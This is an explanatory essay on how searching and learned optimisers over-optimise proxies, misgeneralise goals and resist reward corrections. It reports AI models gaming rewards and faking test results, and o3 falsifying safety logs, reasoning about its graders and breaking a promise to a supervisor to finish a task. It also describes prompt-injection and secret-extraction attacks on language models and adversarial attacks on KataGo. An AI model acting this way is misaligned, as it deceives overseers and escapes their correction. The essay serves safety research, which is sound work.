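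They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, drawing up to 512 answers to each question. The small network was trained only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
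| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer, so the penalty helped there by reducing the influence of a bad reward model. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from favouring correctly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format.

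This remedy relies on the reward model being reliable on typical answers and making its worst errors on unusual ones. The remedy also penalises answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

Another option is to build the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned one this way and used it to select answers on a dataset of film reviews. With 16 samples, the answers it selected beat human-written ones 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for those selected by the ordinary reward model. With 128 samples, the gap was only 2.6 points because the ordinary model's results had kept improving.

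### How much the comparisons can support

These remedies try to get more out of a given proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement the underlying data could support at all. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons between answers and $K$ the limit on KL divergence. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

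$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit. Roughly speaking, gains grow as the square root of $\min(\log M, K)$.

One term arises because moving a distribution by $K$ nats can raise the average of a bell-curve reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the quality of any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers in the data, and the expected maximum of a large group grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its size.

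With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second term is 8.7 nats. Moving the policy more than 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit above about $4.2\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 12%.

The proof covers any policy that learns about quality only from the comparisons, whether it searches at run time or evaluates a trained function. Neither kind of optimisation can extract information that the data do not contain. The result sets an upper limit on quality, but it doesn't predict how far quality falls when an optimiser over-optimises a bad proxy.

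To test the law, Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 when the comparisons had no random errors. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the gain grows slowly is stronger than the evidence that it follows the square root.

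The pattern held even though the true rewards did not quite follow bell curves. The evidence for trained policies is indirect, because the researchers approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the original model's answers instead of training a new policy.

One possible remedy, based on the law, is to set the divergence budget in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This assumes the comparisons are fixed in advance. The theorem does not cover collecting new ones where the policy is currently going wrong, as in repeated rounds of training.

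### When a network learns from a flawed search

Hybrid agents often train a network on the results of a search. *BOND* (2024) trains a language model to match the distribution of best-of-n answers. *Llama 2* (2023) fine-tunes Meta's chat models on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers and, in later versions, then applies reinforcement learning. Only the largest model generates the samples, and the smaller models learn from its selected answers.

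*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of this training can at best match the search it copies. A perfect copy would also make the search's mistakes. In the rare-flaw example, a model that had learned to match best-of-1,000 would give the flawed answer in 63% of single samples, with no reward model present.

Small searches offer little protection if the developer repeats the process. With best-of-10, the flawed answer's probability would go from 0.1% to 1% after one round, 10% after two and 63% after three. These figures assume perfect copying, and a real network might learn the flaw more slowly or spread it to similar answers.

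Before a match in the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, two teams take turns choosing five characters each from a pool of 90. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.94 million of these drafts to predict which team would win. They then ran Monte Carlo tree search with the model's predictions as the objective and trained a policy on the results, as AlphaZero does.

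The trained policy retained the search's bias towards unusual teams. Even without searching, it chose teams containing a rare trio of characters (one that people had fielded together fewer than 25 times) 63% of the time, compared with 5% for human players. One trio, which had appeared 13 times in 3.73 million teams, was the rarest trio in 22% of the policy's teams.

On 260,539 later games between people, however, the model was no more wrong about these rare teams than about common ones. Its main error was on the teams it predicted would benefit most from their combination of characters. The top 10% by predicted benefit won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, and the error was the same size for rare and common teams. This is the winner's curse, the same effect that made the best of 100 answers look better than it was.

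Pessimism about rare teams therefore had little to correct. When Segan and colleagues penalised teams on which 20 models disagreed, the search chose about as many rare teams as before and did not get stronger. Banning rare trios at play time lowered the policy's chance of winning by 2.6 points in simulations. When the same ban had also applied to the search during training, it lowered that chance by only 1.1 points, averaged over eight training runs.

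To measure how much the prediction errors hurt performance, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game in which every team had a known strength. Giving the search these true strengths improved its results by an average of 1.6 points (range 0.2 to 3.6). The trained policy alone did 2.4 points worse than the search with true strengths, but that gap also includes the ordinary benefit of searching.

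The experiment directly measured the policy's inheritance of the search's preferences, but it did not show how much of the policy's loss comes from inherited errors. The tests on real games also used only teams that people had chosen, and the simulations were less reliable for teams that the search had chosen.

A search can also reduce errors before it passes them on. Monte Carlo tree search averages many value estimates, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that in Go the averages were much more accurate than single estimates, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Breadth-first search, which ruined MuZero's play in Sokoban, instead picks the action with the highest individual estimate. We expect a network trained on averaged results to benefit from the cancellation, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimates share.

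## How each kind behaves in unfamiliar situations

In a 2022 essay, Millidge predicted how each kind of optimiser would behave away from its training data. A direct optimiser can depart from its past behaviour without limit, because with enough computation it may find a plan unlike any it has used before. A learned policy should stay close to what it did in training, so Millidge argued that developers could characterise its behaviour precisely before deployment. Millidge based this argument on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a network's error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. The main remaining risk, in Millidge's view, was misgeneralisation, where a policy extends its training to new cases in the wrong way.

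One reader agreed that larger models with more data should misgeneralise less, but doubted that anyone could predict how much less. Developers measure scaling laws on test data that resemble the training data. Situations can be unfamiliar in more ways than any test set can cover.

The maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues described strengthens the objection. While every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward, so we cannot tell them apart using a law fitted to their training scores.

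### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a similarly ambiguous situation. In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it usually ran past the coin to the end.

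They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would show a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can steer towards very bad outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same coin agent to illustrate one way AI models become misaligned.

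This failure differs from over-optimisation because the reward was correct throughout. It doesn't require a mesa-optimiser either, since a policy can run to the right without comparing any options. Millidge's prediction was accurate in the sense that the agent stayed close to its past behaviour. But staying close to past behaviour caused the failure, as it did for the delivery policy that drove to a closed motorway.

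The agent's value function had also learned the wrong thing. It gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through it. Although the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin and its value function gave the highest values near the wall, its policy was simply to move right.

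A hybrid agent whose planner used this value function to evaluate the final states of its plans would aim for the wall. It would have a reason to collect the coin only if its model predicted the coin's reward within the planning horizon.

### How many unusual cases training needs

Varying the layout of CoinRun's levels did not teach the agent to pursue the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

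If training includes no such cases, the reward doesn't favour the right goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation. If a training method may return any capable agent that does well in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

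*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training sets in which revealing levels are rare. In one of its games, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets only within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave this habit in place. To prevent such habits, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two games and about 1% in a third.

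Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

which is the gap between the best possible reward on level $\theta$ and the reward that the current policy $\pi$ gets there. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret is close to 1 on many levels where the cheese has moved. A training program that seeks out high regret will show it more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

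The regret-based methods worked in the corner game when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced method, which calculated regret by solving each maze exactly, worked even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But when it had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The approach also assumes that developers can generate revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them, which may be hard outside simulations.

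### Predicting which goal an agent has learned

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the strongest support for Millidge's claim of predictability. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on one target followed by a second. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in every possible pair from a set of 24 (276 pairs).

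The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as $1/(1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)})$. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

They also predicted preferences from an agent's training history alone. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target reaches a fixed total. Suppose that total is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. The agent then trains on a red ring, which is already worth 1 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 1 equally between red and ring, so red rises to 1.5 and ring to only 0.5.

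If this agent later has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, the model predicts that it will choose the cross 62% of the time, even though its latest target was a ring. As the model predicted, the real agents kept values from the first stage, valued repeated features more strongly, and learned new values less readily when they already had one. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

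So misgeneralisation can follow regular patterns, but Brown and Young found them by testing agents in unfamiliar mazes, not by extrapolating from performance in familiar ones. The patterns may also be specific to the system. Shape usually affected their agents' choices more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, in mazes whose objects differed only in colour and shape. Nobody has shown that a similar model works for a large language model.

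### Whether search repairs a blind spot

Go is a good test of whether search can catch a network's mistakes, because the rules give the search a perfect model of the game. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines policy and value networks with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. With 4,096 simulations per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The opponent loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by leading the game into a type of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

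KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The table combines results from both papers.

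| Defender | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | original | none | 100% |
| Original KataGo | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with defensive training | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with defensive training | retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
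| KataGo, December 2023, with more defensive training | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more defensive training | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Search helped the original KataGo, but not enough to stop the attacker from winning most games. The attacker won 41 out of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move, and 36 out of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

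The reason may be KataGo's value estimates. In games it lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the decisive capture. Suppose the value network rates a losing move at 0.99 and a safe move at 0.60. Every simulation that stops before the capture returns 0.99, while one that reaches the capture returns 0. The average for the losing move falls below 0.60 only when about 40% of its simulations reach the capture. If the policy prior gives the opponent's crucial replies a low probability, reaching that share may take an enormous number of simulations.

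In general, search can correct a learned error if its proposals include a better action, its model predicts the consequences correctly, and it either reaches the real outcome or has a value function that correctly evaluates the positions along the way. KataGo's model is exact, so its errors must come from its proposals and values. If any of these conditions isn't met, search can preserve the network's error, as KataGo's did, or amplify it by seeking out overrated options, as breadth-first search did in Sokoban. MuZero's value function similarly limited its planning in new mazes, even with an exact simulator.

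*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that propose a target and then plan how to reach it. Adding a learned estimator that rejects bad targets reduces goal misgeneralisation, but the agent then depends on the estimator to estimate correctly, in a new situation, which targets the agent can reach.

Defensive training worked well against the attack it covered. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. But each defended version lost many games to an attacker trained specifically against it, usually through a variation on the same weakness. A human can easily learn to handle these variations, so the network seems to have learned particular examples rather than the general idea.

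The vision transformer also lost games, which shows that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its habits. The value function would then get little training on positions that neither side tends to create.

After nine rounds, more search almost completely defeated the newly trained attacker, perhaps because KataGo's values had become accurate enough for a deeper search to use. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of its games even when KataGo used a much larger search. The benefit of search therefore depends on the particular error, and a good result against one attacker is weak evidence about another.

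### More reasoning as a defence for language models

Language models face a similar problem when someone writes a prompt to make them break their instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning helps models resist such prompts. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks.

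On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted in the prompt, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with hostile instructions hidden in a web page. In a few cases, a little more reasoning at first made an attack more successful, apparently because the model needed a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

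Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Longer reasoning did not reliably help against requests for harmful information, and people often disagreed about whether answers to those requests broke the rules.

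Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a safe response: the model must separate instructions from other text, a suitable rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to the case at hand. Their results concern only the last requirement. As in Go, extra computation helps an agent use what it has, but does not supply a missing objective.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Over that range, the share of inserted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and it protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

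The results reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer. By this measure, one model's robustness to inserted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one such leak is 1% in a chain of 100 tokens and 80% in a chain of 16,000.

The two findings are compatible because they come from measuring different things. A model can write out a hostile instruction while reasoning and then decide not to follow it. Wu and colleagues accept that this matters little if the attacker cares only about the final answer, but it matters a great deal if the reasoning contains a secret that the attacker can read. Hiding the reasoning helps, but participants in a public competition still extracted hidden reasoning from both of OpenAI's models.

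Neither study shows that the models were searching. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models having more time to recognise and follow explicit instructions in the prompt, which a model can do without comparing options. They did not test best-of-n or other methods that run several lines of reasoning in parallel.

Intermediate steps can also do harm directly if the model acts while it reasons. Wu and colleagues let models call simulated software tools in the middle of their reasoning and measured how often hostile text led to an unsafe call. The robustness of one model, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000 tokens.

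## Whether the kind of optimiser changes the alignment problem

Millidge argued in a 2022 essay that the kind of optimiser changes the alignment problem. A direct optimiser's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next, so the main thing developers can control is its objective. Aligning a pure direct optimiser therefore means writing an objective that is safe to maximise.

Developers can also control an amortised optimiser's training data. If harmful actions are very improbable in the data, more compute should make the policy safer, because the policy will fit the data more closely. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve alignment. The training data contain no such book, so a better model would only write a more convincing version of what people today might put in one.

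Millidge also thought that sudden jumps in capability were less likely in amortised systems. A chess program that relies on search needs only the rules and a lot of compute, while a learned policy needs millions of games and improves less with each additional batch. For example, if a policy's error were proportional to $D^{-0.1}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

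Millidge expected, though with high uncertainty, that advanced AI would consist mostly of amortised hybrids, because learned functions take so little compute to run. Developers might then be able to instil an approximate sense of human values through training, much as people learn theirs, instead of writing the values down as a score.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward will not necessarily pursue reward. In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how the weights change after an action, but the policy does not use the reward to choose its next action.

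Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. If the robot cares about putting rubbish away, it also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish away.

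Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward does not favour those that want reward over those with other goals that lead to equally high reward. If a robot is rewarded for filling a bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, it gets the same reward whether it wants to fill the bin, wants reward, or likes putting things in red containers. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their main aim.

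This reply leaves open which of these robots training will produce. Turner accepts that an agent can come to value reward, but denies that reinforcement learning guarantees it. Some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume much more exploration than a real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

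Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, builds on this account. It describes an agent's values as "shards", which are learned influences on its decisions. Past rewards have strengthened these influences, and each becomes active in particular contexts. A household robot might have one shard that favours picking up rubbish and another that favours staying away from stairs. If there is rubbish on the top step, the robot's choice depends on which influence is stronger there, and it need not calculate an overall score. Millidge regards shard theory as a description of amortised agents. Turner concludes that developers should ask what kinds of thinking their rewards reinforce, instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise.

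Some of the disagreement arises because "the agent's objective" can mean two things. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase reward, but the trained policy may pursue something else. *Two notions of a goal* notes that when training stops, the agent still chooses actions but its weights no longer change. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, reward can continue to change what it pursues.

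### Agents whose search maximises a score

Millidge agreed with Turner about model-free policies but pointed out that tree search maximises its score directly. An agent like AlphaGo therefore contains both kinds of optimisation. Millidge expected AI to develop towards such combined agents and thought that most of the danger lay in them.

Turner accepted that AIXI maximises reward in theory but considered it a bad way to use compute. For practical agents, Turner suggested asking whether most of the optimisation comes from the search or from the learned estimates at the ends of its branches. Turner gave AlphaZero as an example where most of it comes from the learned estimates, since AlphaZero still played extremely well without tree search.

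AlphaZero's search matters more than this implies. Going by its chess ratings, the version with 400 simulations per move should score about 98% against the policy network alone. The network had also learned from earlier searches. But the search mostly maximises the network's estimates of who will win, and uses the true result only when it reaches the end of a game.

Gwern goes further than Millidge and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports. On this view, model-free learning is a fallback for when nothing smarter is available, and systems like AlphaZero are too important to treat as exceptions. Turner's argument is strongest for a policy acting without search, and it explains less of an agent's behaviour as search plays a larger role.

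### Objections to Millidge's contrast

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A ruthless planner's choices also form a distribution over actions, and a network could learn to copy them. That amortised network would be no safer than the planner in the situations its training covered.

Millidge's claim is best defended as a claim about particular datasets. A model that fits today's text well is unlikely to produce the textbook from 2100. But on this reading, the protection comes from the contents of the data and how the network generalises, so calling a system "amortised" tells us little about its safety unless we know both.

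Training may also select policies that search internally, as it did with the Sokoban agent. Millidge discussed this possibility only in a postscript. The internal searches found so far are narrow, and learned habits can override their results, as in the chess network's forgotten puzzles. However, those networks are small, and developers want AI that can solve unfamiliar problems, a goal that may favour more general search.

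Developers can also add search on top of a learned model, as many language-model agents already do. One reader imagined a planner that uses a language model to propose a few broad strategies, picks the best, and then repeats this for the tactics and individual steps. This would avoid searching the enormous tree of detailed actions that makes planning impractical in the real world.

One defence of Millidge is that choosing among a few proposals adds little optimisation to what the model has already done. Picking the best of ten plans adds at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. But repeated choices add up, and picking the best of ten options at each of 20 stages selects one plan out of $10^{20}$, which is 66 bits. Adding search can also cause the kind of jump in capability that Millidge thought unlikely. For example, search made AlphaZero's network far stronger without changing its weights.

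Finally, an agent that explores enough will put harmful solutions into its own training data. If the agent found a way to fake a test result by chance in one practice run in 100,000, ten million runs would contain about 100 examples. If the faked results earned high reward, training would make faking more likely. One reader asked whether removing such examples would be as hard as removing harmful plans from a search.

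Aligning an amortised agent might be somewhat easier, because developers can inspect the data before deployment, and a reward that penalised faking results would teach the policy to avoid it. But both remedies require a person or program to recognise the faked results. When an agent generates its own data, the quality of that data therefore depends on the quality of the objective, so amortised optimisation differs less from direct optimisation.

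### Where a hybrid's objective resides

In a hybrid agent, several parts can carry an objective, and correcting one of them does not automatically correct the others.

| Part | How it carries an objective | What happens when an operator corrects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | It scores the outcomes that the search predicts. | A hand-written formula changes at once, but a learned reward model needs retraining. |
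| Value function | It estimates the reward beyond the end of the search. | It keeps estimating the old reward. |
| Policy prior | It decides which options the search tries first. | It keeps favouring actions that used to score well. |
| Stopping rule | It decides when an option is good enough. | It may end the search before a better option turns up. |
| Training data | They determine what the next round of training teaches. | They still contain the old rewards and choices. |

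Tschantz and colleagues suggested that a hybrid could stop planning once its learned policy is confident enough. Under that rule, a confident policy could end the planning before a new reward had much effect.

An old value function can prevent a reward correction from working, as in this example. A warehouse robot can deliver to bay A for a reward of 4 or bay B for a reward of 2, and it starts six steps from each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. The robot plans three steps ahead and uses a value function for everything after that. An operator then finds that deliveries to A cause problems and lowers their reward to 1.

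From the starting point, B is now worth $2 \times 0.8^5 = 0.66$ and A only $1 \times 0.8^5 = 0.33$. But both bays are more than three steps away, so the planner's search does not reach the new reward. The value function still gives the route to A a value of $4 \times 0.8^5 = 1.31$, so the robot sets off for A.

Once the robot is three steps from A, the planner can predict the corrected reward of 1 for entering, but the old value function still makes staying nearby look better. When the robot is one step from A, the planner compares entering, which is worth 1, with stepping back, forward and back again. That second plan earns no reward itself, but it ends two steps from A, where the old value function assigns a value of 3.2. Discounted over three steps, this is worth $3.2 \times 0.8^3 = 1.64$, so even here the robot backs away. It will hover near A, delivering nothing, until someone retrains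 the value function.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour. The agents first learned that one end of a grid gave a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. The researchers then cut the 4 to 1 and let the agents gather new experience only near that end. An agent with a good model should be able to work out that the other end is now the better destination from almost everywhere else.

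They compared three simple model-based agents that had learned the original task about equally well. The one that succeeded used its model to update value estimates all over the grid. Another updated only the estimate for the state it was in, so its other estimates stayed out of date. The third agent's model predicted two steps at a time, on the assumption that the agent would keep following its old policy. The two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. They did worse than a model-free agent, which kept walking to the old target and collecting a reward of 1.

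Larger systems had trouble too. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet, which plans at run time, and DreamerV2, which uses its model to train a policy, on a simulated arm with two targets. When the agents kept their old data, their reward models continued to overestimate the reward at the changed target. When the researchers cleared the data, the agents learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere. PlaNet's failure is especially informative because PlaNet is a direct optimiser with no value function, but the reward it maximises is learned.

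An earlier version of the test gave MuZero a better result. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) measured how much performance each agent lost while adapting on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. An ideal planner would score zero. MuZero's best score was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a model-free agent, so its planning helped but did not remove the need for relearning.

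The problem can be avoided. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 adapted to a local change in its environment once its memory discarded only the old records close to the new ones. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) made the test harder by adding random variation to the rewards and, in one version, changing how the environment responds to actions.

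In these tests, the agents had to learn the new reward from experience. An operator who can edit a hand-written reward has an easier task, but the warehouse robot example shows that the edit does not change the value function.

### Retargeting a model's internal search

If a network has learned to search internally, an operator has no reward formula to edit. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes changing the target inside the network instead:

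1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever we want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, because developers would set the mesa-objective themselves. They would still have to choose the right target, and they would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search became good at pursuing the wrong one. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

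The proposal assumes that the model has concepts close enough to ours and that it contains a general search that can accept a new target. Wentworth expects the first assumption to hold because many of our concepts reflect real patterns in the world. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that the relevant concepts might exist but be very fuzzy.

Commenters concentrated on this second assumption. An efficient search relies on heuristics, and those may only suit one goal. For example, the path-finding algorithm A* extends whichever path has the lowest value of

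$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching point $n$ and $h(n)$ estimates the cost from there to the goal. If we change the goal but keep the old $h$, the estimates will mislead the search, just as the old value function misled the warehouse robot. Similarly, if we wanted Stockfish to collect as many pawns as possible, its knowledge of which positions win would be of little use.

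Wentworth replied that some heuristics work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit ignores the walls but is still a useful estimate of the length of the remaining path, and we can calculate it for any destination. A general search might generate such heuristics when it needs them. It might also call itself to solve smaller problems. In that case, developers would replace only the goal of the outermost call and let the search keep setting its own subgoals.

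One critic found this design plausible but expected real models to be more specialised, with search playing a minor role. The experimental evidence so far favours the critic. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect a small reinforcement-learning agent in a toy world. The experimenters could partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes, but they found no long-term reasoning that they could redirect.

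Another difficulty is that the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes comes from the way its search works, so changing its targets would leave that preference in place. We can't tell from one toy agent and one puzzle-solver whether large models will be easier to retarget, but these examples suggest that finding a model's search is only part of retargeting it.

### Whether reasoning models consider their reward

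Turner's rubbish-collecting robot had no thoughts about reward, so training could not strengthen them. Language models, however, are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the original essay suggested.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for such reasoning in o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, for example about what a hidden test will check. They examined a period of reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities, before any safety training.

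Metagaming increased during this period, both on safety tests and on difficult engineering tasks. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, since on one task metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Metagaming also increased in more recent training runs at OpenAI.

Later training had mixed effects on metagaming. On a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time of release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test where good answers would block the model's release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The large drop is ambiguous, because training may have changed the model's motives or merely stopped the model from writing them down.

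The researchers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies from ordinary use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* casts doubt even on the published examples. Written reasoning is weak evidence of motive anyway, since "this will get a high reward" may just mean "this is a good answer".

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and measured how the model behaved. They trained two copies of each o3 checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, on invented articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders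 wanted, not how any AI behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
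| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it keep its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though its company's leaders supposedly wanted the task finished.

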